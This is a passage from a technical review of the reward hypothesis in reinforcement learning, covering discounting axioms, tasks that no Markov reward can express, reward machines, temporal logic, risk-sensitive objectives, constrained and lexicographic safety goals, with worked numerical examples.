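U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

Here Π is the plan the agent follows after action a, and Γ(s, a) is the discount for taking a in state s.

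This argument allows the discount to be 1 or more. Pitis requires only that the far future eventually stops mattering. In a variant of the cliff example, an agent that tries to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides to the middle one. Each attempt has a reward of 25 and a "discount" of 1.2. If the agent keeps trying until it trips and then jumps down, its utility satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), which gives 182.5. The agent would collect unlimited reward if it never tripped, but the probability of that is zero.

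### When only the best policy matches

In the first five rows of the table, value and utility agree, and Pitis proves that this is always possible. For any γ below 1, exactly one reward function makes the value of the optimal policy equal to its utility in every state:

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)]

U* is the utility of behaving optimally from then on. This reward also gives the correct utility for a policy that makes one mistake and then behaves optimally, but it can give the wrong utility for a policy that keeps making mistakes.

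The gap depends on the policy's regret, the value it loses by not behaving optimally. For a policy that stays in one state, Pitis's general formula reduces to

utility = value + [(γ − Γ)/(1 − Γ)] × regret

Staying on the high path has a regret of 70 − (−30) = 100, and staying on the middle path has a regret of 80 − (−20) = 100. Adding the corrections restores the utilities, which are −30 + 80 = 50 for the high path and −20 + 20 = 0 for the middle path. The agent on the high path has lost 20 in utility and the agent on the middle path has lost 80, even though their regrets are the same.

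A constant discount is therefore enough for any preferences that meet Pitis's axioms and have an optimal policy, if we only need a reward whose best policy is the right one. But an agent in training compares imperfect policies, and in a complex task it may never find the best one. That is a good reason for Bowling and colleagues' stricter standard, which requires a reward to rank all policies correctly.

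### Memoryless and additive preferences

Pitis defines preferences over prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a complete policy. He avoids finished trajectories because it is unclear whether to judge them by what happened or by what could have happened, as with a driver who runs a red light and gets home safely. The drawback is that nobody chooses between prospects that start in different states. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) returns to finite trajectories and replaces Pitis's additions with a single axiom, memorylessness. Under this axiom, if two futures can follow the same past, a person's ranking of them must not depend on that past.

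Memorylessness leads to the same kind of formula, u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), where τ is the rest of the trajectory and m(t) is any positive multiplier. Surprisingly, this formula allows a person on a day trip to prefer a hike to a bus ride in the morning and a museum to a café in the afternoon, but prefer the bus ride and café to the hike and museum. Suppose the hike has a reward of 1, the bus ride 0, the museum 10 and the café 8. The hike is so tiring that it multiplies the value of the afternoon by 0.1, while the bus ride has a multiplier of 1. The hike followed by the museum is then worth 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, and the bus ride followed by the café is worth 0 + 1 × 8 = 8.

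A stronger axiom, additivity, rules this out. It requires that replacing one past with another leave a comparison unchanged even when each future is only one branch of a larger gamble and the other branches differ. All the multipliers are then 1, and utility is a plain sum of rewards, so someone can improve one part of a trajectory without considering the rest. A plain sum can still include a constant discount if we treat the discount as a chance that the task ends at each step.

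Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also consider preferences that depend only on where a trajectory starts and ends. A chess player may care only about winning, for example, whereas a gymnast's score depends on the whole routine. When only the start and end matter, utility is the difference between a number assigned to the final state and one assigned to the initial state. The same form appears in the theory of reward shaping.

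Bowling and colleagues proved that the two main axioms, additivity and memorylessness, are both versions of their own axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Additivity is the version in which every γ(t) equals 1, and memorylessness is the version in which γ(t) may exceed 1. Steps that end a task need separate treatment, because after such a step a person is indifferent between futures that they previously ranked. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) handles this by letting each event either preserve or erase all preferences about what follows.

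The two groups interpret the same mathematics differently. Bowling and colleagues count a sum with step-dependent discounts as a "cumulative sum", so they take the reward hypothesis to cover every preference that meets the five axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh treat the multiplier as a second signal and conclude that reward alone can represent only additive preferences. They warn that methods for inferring a reward from behaviour may give poor results unless the person's preferences are additive. Sutton mentions one scalar and no multiplier, which favours Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's reading. But excluding multipliers would also exclude the discounted return that most of the field uses, unless the discount is treated as a chance that the episode ends.

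### Chance and choice

Independence also causes a problem for algorithms that deliberately randomize their choices. Many of them use a softmax policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), so better actions are more likely but every action is possible. A higher β makes the choice less random. These algorithms often add a bonus for spreading choice over several actions. Under independence, a coin flip between two actions worth 1 each is worth 1, but with the bonus and β = 1, the state is worth 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69.

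Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, keeps his earlier formula but applies independence only to chance events in the environment. The agent's own choices follow other axioms, and the bonus represents the value of being able to choose. The main axiom for choices is that the agent's relative preference between two actions must not depend on which other actions are available. He acknowledges that this axiom fails when actions are redundant. If a state's only action is worth 1 and the program lists it twice, the state's value rises from 1 to 1.69, although the agent has no new option. The argument therefore justifies the bonus only when the actions are distinct, and the agent's designer has to check that they are.

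### The agent's goals and the designer's

Bowling and colleagues apply their theorem separately to the two meanings of a "received" reward. In the first setting, which they call subjective goals, the preferences are over histories of the agent's own observations and actions. If these preferences meet the five axioms, the agent can compute its own reward from its latest observation and action.

In the second setting, objective goals, the preferences belong to a designer who has a separate stream of observations and may see more than the agent does. A delivery robot might register only that it has handed over a parcel, while the designer also sees whether the contents are broken. The designer can then prefer one of two deliveries that look identical to the robot, and no reward computed from the robot's own observations can distinguish them. The theorem still applies, but to the designer's histories,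 and the designer has to send the agent the reward.

A goal can therefore fail the fifth axiom in one setting and pass it in the other. If the designer's observations include a record of relevant past events, a reward can be Markov for the designer even though the agent sees only the present. This is one way to express goals that depend on the past.

The designer must also convey the discount. Bowling and colleagues have the designer multiply it into the rewards beforehand, so that the agent receives a single number at each step and only has to add. With a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, the agent would receive 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. This answers the complaint that a discount is a second signal, but the designer now has to keep track of the product of all earlier discounts to compute each number.

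### Reward as syntax

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use a distinction from linguistics to describe how reward relates to preference. Syntax is the form of an expression, and semantics is its meaning. For example, an active sentence and its passive counterpart differ in form but describe the same event. Abel and Ho treat rewards as the basic elements of a language and value as the expression that combines them across time and chance. The meaning of that expression is a ranking of policies.

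On this account, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because doubling every reward in a task leaves the preferences unchanged. The same rewards can also represent opposite preferences when they are combined differently, so a reward function doesn't fully specify a goal without its discount. For example, a steady reward of 1 has a larger discounted sum than a single reward of 5 when γ is 0.9, but a smaller one when γ is 0.5.

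The distinction also helps explain how to combine goals. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue one, and on another occasion the big piece and a small pink one. If the rat averages its two best routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small pieces. It has to combine the goals first, then plan a route for the combined goal.

Notations that can express the same goal may differ in usefulness. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" may lead to much the same behaviour, but the second is easier to plan with because it names something to do rather than something to avoid. Markov rewards have a similar advantage, since they work with the Bellman equation. Abel and Ho suggest that the field chose its rules for combining rewards largely because they make value easy to compute. If so, the popularity of discounted sums is weak evidence that people's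 goals have that structure.

Whether a theory of goals should start from rewards or from preferences is an open question. Shakerinava and colleagues favor preferences because the designer can state a goal without knowing how the environment works, and can compare imperfect policies reliably. But preferences also have to be specified, and Abel and Ho note that researchers have paid little attention to how long a description of someone's preferences would be or how hard it would be to compute with. Pitis conceded in 2019 that there was no obvious way for people to express preferences over whole prospects.

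## Goals that depend on more than the present state

A goal can satisfy all four vNM axioms and still have no Markov reward, because the right action may depend on what the agent did earlier. In 2021, two years before Bowling and colleagues published their fifth axiom, Abel and colleagues found very small tasks of this sort. In their setup, a designer, Alice, succeeds in conveying a task to a learner, Bob, if the values of his policies from his starting state match the task.

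### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues let Alice define a task in any of three ways:

| Task | What Alice specifies | What the reward must do |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | Which policies are good; all others are bad | Give every good policy a higher value than every bad one |
| Ordering of policies | A ranking of policies, which may leave some unranked | Put their values in the same order |
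| Ordering of trajectories | A ranking of trajectories of a fixed length | Put their returns in the same order |

Naming a single best policy can leave out part of a goal, because people usually have views about second-best behaviour too. In a 4×3 grid with a good exit and a bad exit, "reach the good exit quickly" does not settle whether walking straight into the bad exit is worse than staying at the start forever. An ordering of trajectories can also describe how the agent should reach a goal. One example is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else to reach a subgoal in under twenty.

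Abel and colleagues use two standards for whether a reward function captures a set of acceptable policies. The strict standard requires all acceptable policies to tie for the highest value. The loose one allows them to differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Suppose Bob acts once in a left-hand state and then once in a right-hand state, with the same two actions, a₁ and a₂, available in each. Alice wants him to use each action once. "a₁ then a₂" and "a₂ then a₁" are both good, while "a₁ twice" and "a₂ twice" are both bad. No Markov reward makes the two good policies optimal without making the bad ones optimal too:

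1. Suppose "a₁ then a₂" and "a₂ then a₁" are both optimal.
2. One of them begins with a₁ and the other with a₂, so both actions are optimal in the left-hand state.
3. One of them ends with a₂ and the other with a₁, so both actions are optimal in the right-hand state.
4. A policy that takes an optimal action in every state is optimal. "a₁ twice" and "a₂ twice" both do so, which means they are optimal too.

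Suppose Alice tries to get around this by making the reward for a₁ 0.9 higher than for a₂ in the left-hand state. With γ = 0.9, the two good policies then have equal returns only if the reward for a₁ is also 1 higher than for a₂ in the right-hand state. But then taking a₁ twice gives a higher return than either good policy.

The loose standard does not help, because the two good policies can't both have higher values than the two bad ones. Each policy's value is a left-hand reward plus γ times a right-hand reward, and the good policies together collect the same four rewards as the bad ones, so the two pairs have the same average value. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount or how actions move Bob between the states makes no difference.

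The loose standard does help with a similar task, "use a₁ at least once". A reward of 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂ gives the three good policies values of 1.9, 1 and 0.9, and the bad one 0. No reward can meet the strict standard, because any reward that gives the three good policies equal values gives the bad one the same value.

Less artificial tasks have the same problem. Suppose a robot in a grid may start in any square and should always move in the same direction, whichever it picks. If all four one-direction policies are optimal, then every move is optimal in every square, so zigzagging is optimal too. In their announcement of the results, Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot that should go all the way around an obstacle, in either direction. The state includes the robot's square but not which way it has been going, so a reward that makes both circuits optimal also makes it optimal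 to step back and forth between two squares.

Another counterexample arises because Bob never reaches one of the states. Suppose a₂ keeps Bob in the left-hand state, and Alice wants him to take a₂ there and a₁ in the right-hand state. If Bob starts in the left-hand state and always takes a₂ there, he never reaches the right-hand state, so what he would do there does not affect his value. No reward can therefore distinguish the policy Alice wants from one that takes a₂ in both states. She could fix this by starting some of Bob's runs in the right-hand state, so that his action there affects his value.

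### Finding a reward, or showing that there is none

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes a task and a finite environment, and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It starts by computing how often each policy takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less:

ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × Pr(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

These visitation frequencies depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. The value of the policy is each frequency times the matching reward, added up:

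V = Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a)

Value is therefore linear in the rewards, so "policy 1 is better than policy 2" becomes a linear inequality with the rewards as unknowns. The algorithm collects one inequality for each comparison in the task, requires the better policy's value to be higher by at least ε, and finds the rewards that maximize ε. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. The resulting rewards express the task if the maximum ε is above zero; otherwise, no Markov reward can express it.

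These are the visitation frequencies for the two-action task, with γ = 0.9:

| Policy | Left, a₁ | Left, a₂ | Right, a₁ | Right, a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ then a₂ (good) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| a₂ then a₁ (good) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| a₁ twice (bad) | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| a₂ twice (bad) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The good rows add up, column by column, to 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9, and so do the bad rows. More generally, a Markov reward can rank every good policy above every bad one exactly when no weighted average of good rows equals a weighted average of bad rows.

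For a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to check the "fringe", the bad policies that differ from a good one in a single state. Any policy can be made optimal by improving it one state at a time. If every fringe policy is worse than every good one, improvements that start from a good policy can never pass through the fringe, so the optimal policy must be good. Improvements that start from a bad policy must therefore pass through the fringe to reach the optimal policy, so the bad policy is no better than some fringe policy and is worse than every good one. In the 4×3 grid, each good policy has at most 27 fringe neighbours, out of 262,144 policies.

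The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of Alice's description of the task. But the description can be enormous, since a full ranking of the grid's policies would list every one. The method also needs rewards that can take any numerical value. If Alice may use only 0 and 1, deciding whether a reward exists for an ordering of policies is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

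### How common the problem is

To see whether such tasks are rare, Abel and colleagues generated tasks at random. A typical environment had four states and three actions, which allows 81 policies, and in a typical task two of these were acceptable. For each data point they sampled 200 tasks and ran the algorithm on each. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount, the randomness of the environment, and how much the acceptable policies differed. In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. Clearly more tasks were expressible under the loose standard than under the strict one, and fewer were expressible when the acceptable policies were less alike.

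These results show that the counterexamples are not isolated, but random tasks are a poor guide to how often the problem affects real designers. If every policy visits every state, two policies can be the only optimal ones exactly when they differ in a single state. Each of the 81 policies has 8 such neighbours among the other 80, so a randomly chosen pair has a one in ten chance of passing the strict test. But people rarely choose acceptable behaviours at random, and the good policies for a practical task usually have something in common, such as reaching the same place.

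In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to write a reward for the 4×3 grid, with the agent now slipping 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were very cautious and never risked a slip into the bad exit. Q-learning, which learns action values by trial and error, quickly found one of them using the new reward. With the usual +1 and −1 at the exits, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The comparison slightly favours the new reward, because that reward already contains Alice's knowledge of which actions are right.

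### One task in two environments

Even when a reward exists, it may work only in the environment Alice wrote it for. Abel and colleagues prove this with two environments that have the same states and actions. Bob starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In the first environment, a₁ keeps him where he is and a₂ moves him to the other state. In the second, the two actions do the reverse. Alice wants a₁ in state 1 and a₂ in state 2 in both environments.

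In the first environment, this policy takes Bob to state 1 and keeps him there, so a reward of +1 for state 1 and −1 for state 2 expresses the task. In the second, it takes him to state 2 and keeps him there, so the task needs the opposite reward. No reward that depends only on the state makes the policy best in both environments. If Alice does not know which environment Bob will face, she may therefore have no suitable reward to give him, even though one exists for each environment. If she can list the possible environments, she can put all their inequalities into one linear program to find out whether a single reward satisfies them all.

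The proof covers only rewards on states. A reward for taking the prescribed action would work in both environments, but it would only restate the policy. Abel and colleagues suspect that rewards on actions have the same problem in other tasks. The example also assumes that Alice cares about which actions Bob takes, not where they lead. If her goal were simply for Bob to be in state 1, the first reward would be right in both environments, and Bob would learn a different policy in each.

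### What the counterexamples violate

Bowling and colleagues trace the two types of counterexample to different causes. In the unreachable-state case, both policies produce exactly the same histories. Bowling and colleagues assume that a preference between policies must come from a preference between the histories they produce, so they don't count Alice's preference as a goal. This is reasonable if a goal concerns what actually happens, but it excludes a designer who cares what an agent would do in an emergency that never occurs.

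The two-action task describes a preference between histories, but it violates the fifth axiom, under which a past step can shrink later differences in utility but never reverse them. Alice prefers a₂ to a₁ if her first action was a₁, and the first action a₂ reverses that preference. Her preferences are still coherent, because a utility of 1 for each good history and 0 for each bad one satisfies all four vNM axioms, but the reward has no record of the first action.

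### Adding the past to the state

The standard remedy is state augmentation, which adds a record of the relevant past to the state. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolves the two-action example this way. For instance, the right-hand state can be split into "right, after a₁" and "right, after a₂". A Markov reward can then express the task by giving 1 for a₂ in the first of these states, 1 for a₁ in the second, and 0 for everything else. For the robot that circles an obstacle, one extra bit for its direction of travel is enough.

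The number of states depends on how much the agent has to remember. Remembering one yes-or-no fact at most doubles it, and remembering ten can multiply it by 1,024. Recording the entire past always works in principle, but Abel and colleagues point out that the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that learning from them becomes impractical. *DeepDFA* (2026) notes that research on history-dependent rewards has mostly focused on how to build a suitable state rather than on new learning algorithms.

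If the record added to the state is a total of the rewards so far, the agent must keep receiving rewards after deployment or carry a model that predicts them. This requirement is the central point of *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026).

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a systematic way to choose what to record about the past. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) represents the reward function as a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. At each step, a labelling function identifies which relevant events, such as "at the market", are true. These events determine the machine's next internal state, and each transition has a reward.

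*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a mining task in which the agent must collect gold or platinum and take it to a market without stepping on a trap. A simplified machine for it looks like this:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying nothing | Collects gold | Carrying gold | 0 |
| Carrying nothing | Collects platinum | Carrying platinum | 0 |
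| Carrying gold | Reaches the market | Finished | 1 |
| Carrying platinum | Reaches the market | Finished | 1.1 |
| Any of the above | Steps on a trap | Failed | 0 |

Arriving at the market can earn 0, 1 or 1.1, so the reward is not Markov in the agent's location alone, but it is Markov in the pair of location and machine state. A map with 100 squares gives 300 such pairs, not counting those in which the run has ended, and this number does not grow with the length of the run.

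Toro Icarte and colleagues also let the agent see the machine, instead of treating the reward as a black box. This lets the agent learn more from each experience. After carrying gold to the market, it can work out what reward it would have received for the same walk carrying platinum or nothing. In their experiments, agents that used the machine's structure needed less experience and learned better policies.

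Much recent work tries to remove limits of the original design. An ordinary reward machine attaches a fixed number to each transition, so it cannot represent a noisy reward, such as a fluctuating gold price. This matters when a program has to infer the machine from the rewards it observes, though the average price is enough for maximising an expected sum. Ordinary reward machines also need someone to write the labelling function. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) proposes machines that don't need one, and *RM-VLM* (2026) aims to build machines from task descriptions in ordinary language and connect them to what the agent sees.

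A more basic limit is that a machine with a fixed number of states can't count without bound. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, give the example of an agent that moves north some distance and must then move south the same distance. A reward machine can handle this up to a fixed maximum distance, with one state for each distance. Donnelly and colleagues let the machine store the distance as a variable, so it can have infinitely many possible states.

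Donnelly and colleagues also show why the agent needs access to the record. In an earlier system, the agent couldn't observe the state of the monitor that tracked the task, so it could receive different rewards for the same action in the same situation without being able to detect why. When the researchers added the monitor's state to the agent's observations, agents learned history-dependent tasks more effectively.

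### Temporal logic

Designers can also write the goal as a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The mining task becomes "eventually collect metal and after that eventually reach the market, and always avoid traps". A trajectory either satisfies the formula or doesn't, and a policy's value is the probability that it produces a trajectory that does. Software can translate many such formulas into finite-state machines, so the designer doesn't have to work out what must be remembered. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) combines reward machines with a related logic for measured quantities such as speed and distance.

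Temporal logic can express some goals that reward machines cannot. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that reward machines cannot express conditions on infinite sequences, such as "keep returning to the charger forever", which no finite stretch of behaviour can show to be met or broken. But a temporal logic formula can only be satisfied or violated. If three policies each lead with certainty to a different outcome, a formula can sort them into at most two grades, while an ordinary reward can rank all three.

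In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective. For each pair, they checked whether one can express every ranking of policies that the other can. Reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express tasks that the other two cannot. The few formalisms that can express everything the others can, such as an arbitrary ranking of policies, are probably too hard to optimise in general. Subramani and colleagues also warn that methods for learning a reward from people usually assume a reward for each step. Such a method can't learn a history-dependent goal unless its input includes the relevant history.

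### Rescue or revision

The two-action task refutes the assumption, common in practice, that a designer can take the environment's state as given and always find a reward that suits the goal. This assumption is stronger than Sutton's hypothesis, which the task does not refute, because the hypothesis involves a scalar signal but does not require that signal to depend only on the present state. Toro Icarte and colleagues' machines still produce one number per step, and the agent still maximises the expected sum of those numbers, so they fit the hypothesis as Sutton worded it.

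However, the hypothesis is a weaker claim if designers may add anything they like to the state. If the state may contain the whole past, a reward exists for any preferences that satisfy the vNM axioms, so the hypothesis just restates the vNM theorem. It is more informative to ask whether a small record of the past is enough, and the answer depends on the goal. One bit is enough for the circling robot and a few machine states are enough for the miner, but no fixed number of states is enough for matching distances of any length. Designers therefore have to know which parts of the past matter in order to specify the goal.

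Memory also matters more for some of these goals than for others. Alice could reward just one of her two acceptable policies, and Bob would still do something she likes. But she would lose flexibility, because a robot rewarded only for going clockwise round the obstacle would have no reason to try the other way if the clockwise route were blocked. The miner needs memory to do its task. At a crossroads between the mine and the market, it should turn one way before it has collected metal and the other way afterwards, and no policy based on location alone can do both.

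Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, want to abandon reward altogether and call the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress. In their main example, a honey badger must bring honey and flowers to a friend, find a key to a mountain door and drink often enough to stay alive. They replace the reward with a function f that gives the probability of completing the goal at each step and a function c that gives the probability of violating no constraint. The agent maximises its chance of finishing without a violation:

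κ(s) = the largest, over actions a, of f·c + (1 − f)·c × Σ P(s′ | s, a) κ(s′)

This has the form of a Bellman equation with a reward of f·c and a step-dependent discount of (1 − f)·c, so the badger is still maximising a cumulative reward by Bowling and colleagues' definition. Ringstrom and Schrater have a stronger, practical objection that a value function merges everything into one number and must be recomputed when the goal changes. Their method instead records which events a plan is likely to cause, and when, so an agent can reuse the plan for other goals. They also find reward machines and similar devices too rigid for needs such as thirst, which changes even when the agent does nothing.

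## Risk, hard limits and values that resist comparison

A record of the past helps when the right action depends on what happened earlier. But the reward hypothesis also requires averaging over chance outcomes and putting everything a designer cares about on one scale. Some goals don't seem to fit these requirements, however much the agent remembers.

### A penalty on variance

Suppose a fair coin flip gives an agent a first reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2 with equal probability, which gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of its first reward, its total is exactly 1. A designer who dislikes risk might score each policy by its mean minus λ times its variance. The first policy scores 1.5 − 0.25λ and the second scores 1, so the second scores higher when λ exceeds 2.

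To choose the opposite, the agent must remember the first reward. Bowling and colleagues use this task to show that there can be no Markov reward that captures a dislike of risk, and they propose state augmentation to fix this. If the state records the first reward, the designer can give a reward of 1 for choosing the opposite and 0 for anything else.

That recovers the best policy but not the designer's whole ranking. Let λ be 4, and compare three policies that all choose 1 after a first reward of 0:

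| How often the agent chooses 1 after a first reward of 1 | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three times in four | 1.375 | 0.234 | 0.4375 |
| Always | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The middle policy is a random mixture of the other two, but it scores lower than both. This violates the independence axiom, which requires a mixture of two gambles to rank between them. The expected sum of any reward also places a mixture between its components, even if the reward depends on the entire past, so no reward can reproduce this ranking.

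The penalty is also a strange way to express caution. After a first reward of 1, the agent turns down another guaranteed 1, which lowers its total in that case without raising it in any other. Few designers would want that, so the example is a weak objection to the reward hypothesis.

### A utility for the whole return

Economists usually model risk aversion with a concave utility function, which rises more slowly as the total grows. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares a certain reward of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher mean, 5.5. But if utility is the square root of the return, the certain 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of only 1.66. Ranking policies by E[u(G)], the expected utility of the return, satisfies the vNM axioms because u assigns one number to each whole outcome.

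Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward generally can't make an agent risk-averse about the return of another Markov reward. If two Markov rewards share a fixed discount of at least 0.5 and rank all infinite trajectories in the same order, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. A designer therefore can't replace a reward with another whose return is the square root or logarithm of the original return.

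The reason is that a gamble's appeal depends on what the agent already has. Suppose it has collected 20. Taking the certain 5 gives a utility of √25 = 5, while the gamble gives an average utility of (√31 + √20)/2 ≈ 5.02. The agent should therefore gamble, though it should refuse the same gamble when it has collected nothing.

The agent needs to remember only a running total. If each step's reward is again the change in utility, an agent that has already collected 20 receives a reward of 0.53 for taking the certain 5 and 0.55 on average for taking the gamble. The agent is then maximising an ordinary expected sum of rewards.

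The theorem also depends on the fixed discount. If the discount can vary by step, as Bowling and colleagues allow, one standard form of risk aversion needs no memory. When rewards are non-negative and the original total G is undiscounted, giving each step with reward r a new reward of 1 − e^(−αr) and a discount of e^(−αr) produces the exponential utility 1 − e^(−αG). For example, if e^(−αr) is ½, one step is worth 0.5 and two are worth 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75, which matches the utility of the doubled total, 1 − (½)².

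In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues make the stronger claim that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives. This holds for only some attitudes to risk, because a concave utility is risk-sensitive and satisfies independence. Their example is a paradox described by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so independence requires the same preference in both cases. No utility function fits this pattern, so no reward does either.

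### Optimising the distribution of returns

Another reply is to keep the reward and change what the agent does with it. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, have the agent learn the whole distribution of its future return instead of only the mean. They also add a running total, which they call the stock, to the state. To allow for discounting, the agent rescales the stock at every step:

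new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ

With γ = 0.9, a first reward of 9 becomes a stock of 9 / 0.9 = 10. If the next reward is 5, the stock and that reward add up to 15, which is the discounted return, 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 13.5, divided by 0.9. At any point, the stock plus the return still to come equals the discounted total from the start, up to a known factor. An agent that controls the distribution of this sum therefore also controls the distribution of the total.

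This method can maximise expected utilities and handle objectives such as conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst runs, such as the worst 10%. It can also keep several quantities near a target, as the body does with temperature and blood sugar. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could finish with any of a range of scores, and the researchers chose the score by setting the initial stock.

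Ávila Pires and colleagues show how to turn some of these objectives into ordinary reward maximisation by redesigning the reward. They also prove that classic dynamic programming, which tracks only expected values, can't optimise all of them even when the state includes the stock. One limit of their own method is that, when γ is below 1, the rescaling must not change which distribution the designer prefers. The approach gives up the "expected value" in Sutton's hypothesis, but the reward can still be one number per step.

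### Limits on an average

Designers often want to maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit. In a constrained Markov decision process, both quantities are expected totals. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses L or R twice:

| History | Total of r₁ | Total of r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the expected total of r₁ while keeping the expected total of r₂ at 0 or above. An even gamble between RL and RR has an expected r₂ of 0, so it meets the limit and is preferred to getting LL for certain, which does not. If each option is replaced with a coin flip between that option and RR, both new gambles meet the limit. The first has an expected r₁ of 0.25 and the second has 0.5, so the preference reverses, which violates independence.

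The limit also violates continuity. The even gamble between RL and RR is better than an even gamble between LR and RR, which meets the limit but earns no r₁. Both are better than LL. Continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one. But adding any chance of LL to the best option takes the expected r₂ below 0, so every such mixture is worse than the middle option. (Bowling and colleagues' text has RR as the worst option here, but RR meets the limit, so the argument needs a history such as LL.)

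A weighted sum of the two rewards doesn't solve the problem. Within the limit, the agent does best by producing RR half the time and LL or RL the other half, for an expected r₁ of 0.5. If the reward is r₁ + ½r₂, then LL, RL and RR are all worth 0.5, so breaking the limit every time is as good as respecting it. A smaller weight on r₂ makes breaking the limit better, and a larger one makes the agent always choose RR.

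Bowling and colleagues regard this as a problem with the goal rather than with rewards. Suppose a coin flip leads to RR on heads and lets the agent choose between LL and RR on tails. Choosing LL on tails is best, because the heads branch offsets it and the average r₂ is 0. But if tails had been certain from the start, LL would have broken the limit. So the best choice after tails depends on what would have happened after heads. This is reasonable for a company that has to limit a fleet's average emissions, since clean trips offset dirty ones. It is much harder to defend when the limit is on the risk to a particular person, who gains nothing from a safe run that never happened.

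### Safety before everything else

A designer may instead want to avoid a particular outcome above all else. Shakerinava and colleagues express this as an axiom called Safety First, under which any gamble with some chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every gamble with none. The axiom violates continuity but not independence.

No finite penalty has the same effect. Suppose a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 10 but has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. The penalty for disaster has to be about 9 million to make the safe action better. If the chance is one in a billion, the penalty has to be about 9 billion.

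In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that preferences satisfying every vNM axiom except continuity have a utility made up of several numbers in order of priority. We compare two gambles by the average of the first number, and use the average of the second only to break an exact tie. Such preferences are called lexicographic because a dictionary orders words in the same way, by their first letter and then their second. Safety First needs only two numbers. A safe outcome gets 0 followed by its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome gets −1 followed by 0. The average of a gamble's first number is then minus its probability of disaster.

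Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to sequences of steps. In one example, an agent gives up a high reward because the route to it is riskier. From another square, where both routes are equally risky, it goes for the reward. They prove that lexicographic problems, like ordinary ones, have a policy that doesn't randomise and is best from every starting state. Constrained problems may have no such policy. The proof assumes that every component is discounted, but their own formula doesn't discount the probability of safety.

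The drawback is that the second number rarely matters. If every route has a slightly different risk of a crash, a self-driving taxi must take the safest one even if it adds ten hours, and not driving at all is probably safer still. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic goals suit only objectives that can't be traded off, and that such objectives may be uncommon in practice. They also note that a single reward may be enough in a known environment. If there are finitely many policies to compare, there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk between them, so a single reward with a large enough crash penalty selects the same best policy as the lexicographic goal.

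### Keeping options open

Another kind of safety instruction concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can obey this instruction without ever going back. Two runs can look identical even if the door behind the agent was locked in only one of them.

In any single environment, an ordinary reward can rank policies the same way a modal task does. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment. To write a reward for one environment, the designer would have to list every state from which the agent can get back. This requires a map of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

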